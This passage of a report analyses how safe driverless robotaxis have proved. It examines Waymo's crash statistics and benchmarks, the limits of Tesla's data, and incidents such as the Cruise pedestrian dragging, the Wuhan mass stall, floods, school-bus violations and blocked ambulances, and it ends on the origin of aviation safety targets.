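Critics complain that companies have too much influence over the standard for acceptable risk as well as the evidence. An industry white paper defined acceptable risk partly by what the developer accepts, alongside legal and social criteria. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that this seems to give developers "an outsized vote".

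Truck drivers have made a similar complaint about Aurora. Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, told Schremmer that a voluntary report of test results and simulations wasn't enough to prove the trucks were ready. His members stand to lose work to driverless trucks, but they also share the road with them, and their self-interest doesn't make his complaint about the evidence wrong.

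The best defence of the present arrangement is that only the developers have the recordings, the software and the staff who understand them. A regulator would need all three to repeat Waymo's crash prediction, and would have to redo the work for each major release. Webb and colleagues add that because Waymo owns and controls its fleet, it can expand slowly and correct a problem faster than a manufacturer that has sold its cars to the public.

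These are good reasons for developers to do the analysis, but not for them to choose the pass mark or be the only people who see the results. Edge Case had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff, which suggests that outsiders can examine confidential evidence.

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited how Waymo manages its safety case and its remote assistance. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and spent several days watching the remote operation. They confirmed that Waymo followed industry guidance, but following good procedures doesn't prove that a predicted crash rate is correct.

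A regulator could test the predictions without repeating the simulations by requiring each company to file its targets and predicted crash rates confidentially before a launch, then comparing them with what happened. Waymo already makes this kind of comparison internally. A company that repeatedly predicted too few crashes would lose credibility, however good its procedures looked. But checking predictions of serious injuries would take millions of miles of driving, and a company about to remove its first driver has no earlier driverless predictions to check. An assessor whom the company neither chooses nor pays would be most valuable at that point.

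## Have cars without drivers proved safer?

Once a company removes the driver, it can count the crashes its cars have without one instead of predicting them. So far, only Waymo has driven enough driverless miles, and published enough about them, to support a detailed comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes involving these cars, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas.

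| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The first row means that Waymo had three crashes in which someone died or suffered a serious injury, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, so luck may have helped. But even if Waymo's cars would normally have nine such crashes over this distance, their rate would still be about 85% below the human benchmark.

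The advantage varies with the type of crash.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |
| Vehicles colliding sideways | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
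| Secondary crash, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance. A car can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it, though braking unexpectedly can make a collision more likely.

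The airbag figures are also inconclusive for head-on and secondary crashes, where the differences are not statistically significant. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, compared with 13 expected, and 19 such secondary crashes, compared with 30 expected.

### What would human drivers have done?

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets. Crowded districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each district by its share of the company's own mileage.

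Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but it would look twice as bad if it were compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury rate in its human benchmark by nearly half. Without that correction, Waymo's injury rate would be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag crashes for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

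The adjustment for location matters more. Waymo's injury rate is 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% below it in Los Angeles, mainly because the benchmarks differ. They are 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86.

Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes from each whole urban area, which for San Francisco includes Oakland and other places outside Waymo's territory at the time. Their human injury rate for San Francisco is only 1.27. Waymo's current rate there is still 47% lower, and its rates in Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin are 50% to 63% lower by the same calculation. This comparison is biased against Waymo because it counts every injury alleged in Waymo's crashes but only police-recorded injuries for human drivers. A different benchmark could shrink Waymo's advantage a lot, but would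 probably not reverse it.

### How independent is the evidence?

Waymo's researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed study, which covers the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85% fewer serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo also measures its own mileage and writes its own crash reports. Peer reviewers can check the study's method, and others can repeat the calculation with data Waymo publishes, but neither check confirms that the mileage is right.

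Hiding a serious crash would be difficult, because companies must report any alleged injury or inflated airbag to NHTSA, which can investigate gaps in the reporting. Errors are more likely to come from the way Waymo classifies crashes. It requests a police report only when its own federal report lists an injury as serious or fatal, and it marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. The human benchmark uses police classifications, so Waymo may miss crashes that the police considered serious and the company didn't. But even if it had missed as many as it found, its rate of serious crashes would still be about 90% below the benchmark.

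Waymo also chooses which results to show first. In June 2025 it refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes, although the downloadable files still include minor crashes (Waymo, 2025).

Insurance claims offer a partial check, because injured people and owners of damaged cars have a financial reason to file them. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the study as an unpaid partnership between the two companies. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

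The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage, and Waymo staff co-wrote it. Unlike the crash data, it mostly leaves out crashes in which someone else ran into a Waymo, because it counts liability claims, which people usually make against the party they blame.

The IIHS analysis is the most independent of the three. The researchers read 736 federal reports on automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have told the police about the crash in only 22% of cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries.

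The IIHS researchers chose the human data and classified the crashes, but they took the mileage from Waymo and the crash descriptions from company reports. Their results were weaker in some cities. Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and was 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, where it now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. The researchers also found that Waymo had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers did, based on three crashes.

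All these studies combine data from many software versions, so they describe Waymo's past safety better than that of its latest release. The cars could also get help from remote staff, so the crash rates reflect the whole service, not just the driving software.

### Empty cars, easier streets and newer vehicles

Robotaxis often travel empty, with no occupants to hurt. In the IIHS data, nobody was on board in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. Six of those 31 caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with occupants. If crashes of empty cars had been as likely to hurt someone as crashes of occupied ones, Waymo's advantage in crashes with actual or possible injuries would have fallen from about 75% to 66%.

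Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and its rate of airbag crashes is also 82% below the benchmark. Empty cars therefore explain some of the reduction in injuries but probably not most of it. Having fewer people in the path of a crash benefits the public, but not a passenger. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel that benefit by adding traffic. At Waymo's reported injury rate, however, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before total injury crashes rose.

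Easier driving could also explain some of the gap. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's own benchmark should correct for part of this, because it accounts for where the company's cars drive, district by district. It doesn't adjust for time of day, which may make Waymo look less safe than it is, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. None of the results show how the cars would perform on freeways or in snow.

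They also don't establish how a robotaxi compares with a professional driver. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo says it can't compare its cars with taxis and ride-hailing because no public source gives both crashes and mileage for those services.

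Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, and newer cars have better safety equipment, which could explain Waymo's lower claim rates. Swiss Re tested this by comparing Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of the cars accounts for very little of the difference.

The benchmark is also an average of all drivers, so it is easier to beat than British law's standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo has no crash rate for careful drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. But careful drivers could match Waymo's record on serious crashes only if careless or impaired drivers caused about 95% of human drivers' serious crashes. That seems unlikely, although Waymo's advantage over careful drivers must be smaller than its advantage over all drivers.

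### Why the death rate is still uncertain

Kalra and Paddock used an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The rate changes from year to year, but any rate from 1.0 to 1.25 gives roughly three. A fleet with the average death rate would have a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance and a 20% chance of at most one.

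This comparison is only rough, because the national figure counts people killed and Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes. The IIHS data allow a closer one. On surface streets in Waymo's urban areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Six is higher than three partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. It is probably too high a benchmark for Waymo, whose cars spend more of their time on slow streets.

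Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars up to the end of 2024. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes for later miles, but its count of three serious-injury crashes includes any fatal ones. So its cars have been in between zero and three fatal crashes, unless Waymo lacks the police report for another. If six is the right benchmark, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, but none only 0.2% of the time. Zero fatal crashes would therefore be strong evidence that Waymo prevents deaths, while three would be weak evidence.

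Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its total would include a death caused by a speeding driver who hit a stopped robotaxi. This is fair because the human benchmark includes such crashes too. Anyone who excluded Waymo's blameless crashes would also have to exclude those of blameless human drivers.

Waymo says it will report on deaths separately once it has driven far enough to detect a difference. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would have to drive about 1.1 billion miles to show that its death rate is half the national rate. Waymo (2026) says it now drives more than 4 million miles a week, so at that pace it would need roughly another four years. For now it also cites a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like any such replay,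 the simulation leaves out deadly mistakes that only a machine would make.

### Tesla takes out its monitors

Tesla has driven much less than Waymo and published less about its driving. It launched its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a person on board to monitor it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Within weeks, NHTSA contacted the company about videos of its cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, CBS News reported in *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

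From July to November 2025, Tesla reported nine crashes over roughly 500,000 miles. Jacobs concluded in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that the cars crashed nearly ten times as often as people. But that compares Tesla's federal reports, which include minor bumps, with human crashes reported to the police. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample, there were two, or about four per million miles, which is close to the human rate of 4.06. The share of serious crashes may be higher, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents in June 2025. The cars also had monitors, so this is a crash rate under human supervision.

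Tesla began carrying passengers without monitors in January 2026, but in March Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) counted only one such car. On 25 October the Texas register listed 970 Tesla robotaxis, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*, a report on a French site for Tesla enthusiasts. Nearly half were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. On 3 September, the day the Cybercab entered service, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the model, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

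The claimed mileage grew even faster. In July Tesla announced 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 3 September the total had passed one million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That total may include miles driven with a chase car behind or with staff watching remotely.

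Some of the crashes happened while remote staff were driving. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* lists five, all at low speed:

- In July 2025 in Austin, a car wouldn't move, and a remote operator drove it over a curb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour.
- In January 2026 in Austin, an operator hit a construction barrier at 9 miles per hour.
- In May in Houston, a car hit a tree stump.
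- In August in Dallas, an operator moved a stopped car into a parked SUV at less than half a mile per hour.
- In August in Austin, an operator hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mile per hour.

Monitors were on board for the first two, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate the crash rate for remote driving. Waymo told Senator Markey that its staff don't drive its cars remotely. They have a tool that can move a blocked car at up to 2 miles per hour, but Waymo said they had used it only in training.

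### What a few million miles can show

Tesla Mag reports that the company's count had reached 3.1 million miles by 18 October. Even if none of those miles included a serious-injury crash, the 3/*n* formula would rule out only rates above about five times the human benchmark. An average human driver would have about an even chance of driving that far without such a crash.

More common crashes are more informative. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 4.1 airbag crashes over the same distance, and its own cars had none. If the estimate is right, cars that crashed at the human rate would have had less than a 2% chance of having none. This is real evidence that the service is safer than human driving in the conditions Tesla has chosen for it, although the estimate is Tesla's own. Tesla expected human drivers to have only about 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over that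 distance, so the absence of such collisions is almost no evidence that its cars are safer for them.

Tesla's claim of zero injuries is weaker than it sounds, because the company counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. By Tesla's own account, this rule excludes a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. In September, a Tesla in Dallas drove over a pothole at 29 miles per hour, and a passenger said they had sought medical care, according to the federal filing summarised in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

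Both crashes would probably count as injury crashes under Waymo's rules. Assuming the Dallas car had no monitor, two in 3.1 million miles would be 0.65 per million, almost the same as Waymo's rate. But two crashes are consistent with any true rate from about 0.1 to 2.3 per million miles, and there may have been other crashes.

Headlines about Tesla's crashes can also overstate the harm. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) noted eight Cybercab crashes in two months. According to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months*, four of those cars had test drivers, including one that crashed at 53 miles per hour. The four in the robotaxi service were travelling at 5 miles per hour or less, and other drivers caused two of those crashes. Across all 43 robotaxi reports that Tesla had filed, the median speed before the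 crash was 1 mile per hour. These low speeds are reassuring about the harm done so far, but they are little evidence of how the cars would cope with faster traffic.

Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that on 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles without making clear whether they included supervised ones. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect mileage by month and place, listing supervised and driverless miles separately, so that outsiders can calculate crash rates for every company, not just Waymo.

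## What new harms appear when no human is at the controls?

Waymo's crash rate is well below the human benchmark, but avoiding crashes is only part of a driver's job. Drivers also check what they have hit, get a broken-down car off the road, turn back from a flooded street and move when a paramedic waves at them. Once a company removes the driver, its software or remote staff must do all this. When they fail, they may injure someone, but they may also block an ambulance or strand a passenger, and crash statistics usually miss those failures.

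A failure in a driverless car is better evidence that the company removed the driver too early if a person on board would have prevented the harm and the company could have found the problem beforehand. A failure alone doesn't prove this, because any large fleet will meet situations that didn't come up in testing.

### Why the Cruise car moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. Cruise (2024) published two reviews of what happened next, a legal one by Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by Exponent.

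After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, threw her in front of the Cruise car and drove away.

Cruise's software had predicted that the woman's and the Nissan's paths would cross, but it didn't account for a possible collision. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It began to brake a quarter of a second before impact, when it detected something in the road ahead, and the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

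Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. But Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses Exponent's measurements to argue that the car would have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, about 21 feet ahead. At 18.4 miles per hour, a car braking hard (at 0.8 g) needs about 14 feet to stop. That leaves about a quarter of a second for the system to react and the brakes to engage, which is too short for a person but perhaps not for a computer.

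Koopman also criticises the car's earlier driving. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone before it arrived. A slower car would have had more time to respond when she came back.

The car ran over her and stopped with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later it moved forward again, for two reasons:

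- The software thought something had hit the side of the car. Its laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. If the software had registered a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact, its instructions were to pull over in the outermost lane.
- The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software kept looking for a place to stop.

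The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Her body made one wheel slip, which the software treated as a mechanical problem, and the car stopped about seven seconds after it had started moving again. One of its cameras had her legs in view the whole time. Better recognition of pedestrians wouldn't have been enough to prevent the dragging, because after a collision the software already treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, but it had the wrong location for her.

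The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. A safety driver would normally take over after a collision, so Cruise's supervised miles probably provided little evidence of how the software would behave after one.

A person on board might not have prevented the first impact but very probably could have prevented most of the dragging. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. Koopman suggests a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, which could have prevented the dragging without a person on board. He suspects Cruise wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because people had complained so much about robotaxis blocking traffic.

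Cruise's crash count isn't enough to show whether it removed the driver too early. According to Cruise, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and at the benchmark rate human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash over that distance. Koopman thinks the removal was premature because Cruise had already had many warnings. Smart Cities Dive reports that people began complaining about stranded cars and erratic driving almost as soon as the service started in summer 2022, and that people also accused the cars of getting in the way of emergency vehicles. Koopman's argument is convincing because these incidents suggested that Cruise's cars couldn't reliably do what a driver does when a trip goes wrong.

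### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. That day the company briefed the California DMV, NHTSA and San Francisco officials. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let it "speak for itself". The city's transport, police and fire departments saw the full video and discussed the dragging. In the meetings with the DMV and NHTSA, the internet connection was poor, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

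The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, but its first two written reports to the agency left out that the car had dragged the woman. Journalists saw only a video that ended before the Cruise car hit her.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the car's behaviour suggested others in the fleet couldn't respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

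Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. This finding deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. The firm also heard second-hand that, after the DMV meeting, one employee said they had "dodged a bullet". Koopman thinks Cruise's poor communication, more than the crash, forced it to shut down its service. Since the DMV relied on both grounds, we can't tell whether a frank account would have saved the permit.

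A driver would have been a witness, though having one wouldn't have made executives more candid. Without a driver, Cruise's managers took hours to piece together what had happened. Remote contractors had seen the car pulling over and heard the bumps, and another contractor had photographed a trail of blood on the street. Yet the first clear message about the dragging that investigators found in Cruise's internal chat came from an engineer at 3:45 the next morning. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise had done so.

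### When many cars stop at once

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 gets stuck once a year. If the failures are independent, about three cars get stuck each day, which a few recovery crews can handle. If one fault stops all 1,000 cars on the same evening, the yearly rate is the same, but the crews can't reach most of the cars for hours.

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from the technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped on roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan, a traffic officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026). Police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some were in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).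 Police reported no injuries, although one video appeared to show a collision.

The police blamed a system failure. Apollo Go's customer service told local media the problem was with the network, but Baidu had given no official cause when the trade publication EVMagz reported this. If the cars needed a network connection to keep driving, remote staff may have lost contact with them just when the staff were most needed.

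A driver in each car could probably have steered it to the side of the road if the steering and brakes still worked. The Wuhan incident is also fairly strong evidence that human drivers were removed too early. Only a big fleet can block roads all over a city, but a Level 4 car should be able to reach a safe place by itself, and the middle lane of a ring road is not a safe place. A company can test this ability with a single car by disconnecting it from the network on a closed course.

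On 20 December 2025, a blackout cut power to about a third of San Francisco, according to Mission Local (2025). Waymo's cars mostly kept working. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the cars sent requests for confirmation faster than remote staff could answer them, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

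A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose 800 cars each send one request at about the same time, 70 people are on duty, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Each person has 11 or 12 requests to answer, so the last cars wait nearly six minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. On a normal day the same staff would answer almost immediately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks. That may have made it harder for cars to reach anyone.

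Some robotaxis also got stuck behind other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that staff may have to move certain cars first to clear a jam like this. That is difficult if the company's remote assistance treats each car separately. Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to park and brought them back to its depots in groups. It then began updating the whole fleet to give cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. Only another large blackout would show whether this is enough.

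Drivers on board would have prevented the queue, because they could have judged for themselves when to cross. I don't think this shows that Waymo removed them too early, since ten driverless cars would have caused little trouble in the same blackout. It does suggest that Waymo expanded the fleet without enough remote staff, or while the cars still relied on them too much. The company could have foreseen this problem, especially in a city where earthquakes are expected.

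### Floods, school buses and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed but drove in, and the water swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026). KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that, in the recall that followed, the company told NHTSA its cars "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when they detect a lane that may be too flooded to cross. A car could therefore detect the flooding and still drive into it.

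Waymo's recall covered up to 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). As a temporary fix, Waymo updated its maps, tightened its weather limits and restricted access to faster roads where flash floods might occur. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* reports that the company was still working on a permanent fix.

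Later in May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta despite the temporary fix. The company then suspended its service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

An alert safety driver would probably have stopped at the edge of the water, although ordinary motorists drive into floods too. Floods are rare on any one street but not in Texas as a whole, and Waymo could have tested in simulation what its cars did after detecting one. Suspending the service in bad weather deals with the risk without putting drivers back in every car, but only if the company can tell in time which roads will flood.

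Waymo has had even more trouble with school buses, which American drivers must not pass while children get on or off. By 20 November 2025, the Austin school district had documented Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 19 times. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR (2025). Five of the 19 cases happened that month, after Waymo said it had updated its software (CBT News, *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*).

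In December Waymo recalled the software but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It believed its latest updates were good enough. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including some after the recall. Another followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The recall didn't eliminate the violations. They may have become rarer, but schools were also closed for part of the winter, so any decline may not be due to the recall.

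The 12 January violation was the one in which remote staff gave the car wrong information. According to Land Line, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. The NTSB found that six vehicles passed the bus in all. So people on the spot can make this mistake too, but a trained safety driver a few yards from a flashing bus would be much less likely to make it.

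This is better evidence than the floods that the driver was removed too early, because school buses make these stops every school day and Waymo could have tested for them thoroughly. Waymo could still have chosen a narrower remedy than a driver in every car, such as keeping its cars off bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times until it had shown that the fault was gone. None of the violations described here caused a crash, so the company's crash rate would have been no worse if it had never tried to fix the fault.

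On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas that firefighters hadn't yet cordoned off. It braked hard and stopped, then reversed on a remote worker's instructions, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Nobody was hurt. Zoox updated all 105 of its cars to detect and respond to heavy smoke "in certain situations" (Quartz, 2026). In its recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (NHTSA, 2026), Zoox said it had found no other event of this kind, so it will have few chances to see on the road whether the fix works.

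A person with a brake pedal would almost certainly have stopped before the smoke. Suppose a car encounters a scene like this once per 10 million miles. A company that tests for a million miles has only about a 10% chance of seeing one, while a fleet that drives four million miles a week encounters one every two or three weeks. No company can find every hazard this rare through road testing before it removes the driver. It could still require its cars to slow down and stop whenever they can't see far enough ahead, whether the cause is smoke, dust or something nobody has thought of. A general rule like this would cause more unnecessary stops.

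### Blocked ambulances

Shortly before Zoox announced its recall, the head of NHTSA told robotaxi companies that there was a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026). A video described by the Dallas Observer shows a Waymo car blocking an ambulance in Austin on 1 March 2026, near a mass shooting in which three people died. A city official said that stalled Waymos had impeded emergency vehicles during the San Francisco blackout (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, 2025).

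If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, no one will record the death as a robotaxi crash. It would also be hard to show that the delay caused the death, so this harm may be larger than any figures show. It may also be smaller, because people are more likely to notice and film a driverless car blocking an ambulance than an ordinary one. Austin's published count of incidents with automated vehicles had reached 31 for 2026 by mid-May. To show whether robotaxis obstruct emergency crews more often than human drivers do, a city would need the robotaxis' mileage and a similar count for human drivers.

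A driver on board would prevent many of these obstructions, because a police officer can wave or shout at the driver and expect the car to move within seconds. Remote staff can sometimes do the same job. After the Cruise crash, emergency workers asked remote staff through the car's own link to keep it still while they freed the woman, and it did not move. This works less well when the staff have hundreds of other cars to handle. Axios warns that during an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block the roads when ambulances and fire engines need them.

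These incidents have recurred for several years and at several companies, so rarity is a poor excuse for them. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA wants to finalise competency standards for automated vehicles before President Trump's term ends. Before a company removes the driver, regulators could require it to show that its cars give way to sirens, follow an officer's hand signals and let emergency workers move them quickly if they get stuck.

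### Stranded passengers

When robotaxis stalled in Wuhan one evening, passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Some waited up to 90 minutes and said they couldn't reach customer support, according to reports collected in Ground News' *Baidu Apollo Go Robotaxis Stall in Wuhan After System Fault*. Official accounts recorded no injuries, so a safety measure based on injuries would miss these harms.

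Passengers can tell a Waymo or Tesla car to pull over, and Zoox has a button that calls its support staff, according to Engadget. These controls help if a passenger falls ill or notices the car driving strangely. But the software still chooses where to pull over, so the command may not help much when the software has misinterpreted the road. A call for help depends on the network and on someone being free to answer, and in Wuhan the car had already stopped in the wrong place.

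A taxi driver can move the car, or at least tell passengers which door to use and when it is safe to get out. Without a driver, the car needs some way to reach the roadside after its main system fails, and the company needs enough staff to talk to every passenger in a large breakdown. Regulators could check both by making a company shut down part of its fleet in a drill, with its own employees as passengers, and measuring how long the last passenger waits for help.

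## Why do airliners still carry two pilots?

A robotaxi in trouble can stop, but an airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so its fallback may have to work for hours. FLYER, a British aviation magazine, shows an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots kept their hands hovering over the controls. Regulators still require two pilots on large airliners. One reason is that the usual argument for an aircraft's safety depends on pilots handling many of its failures.

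### Where one in a billion comes from

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours.

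Adding up the risk from every possible fault proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, such as a complete loss of control of the tail. They divided the total allowed risk, one accident per 10 million flight hours, equally among these conditions, which limited each to one accident per billion hours.

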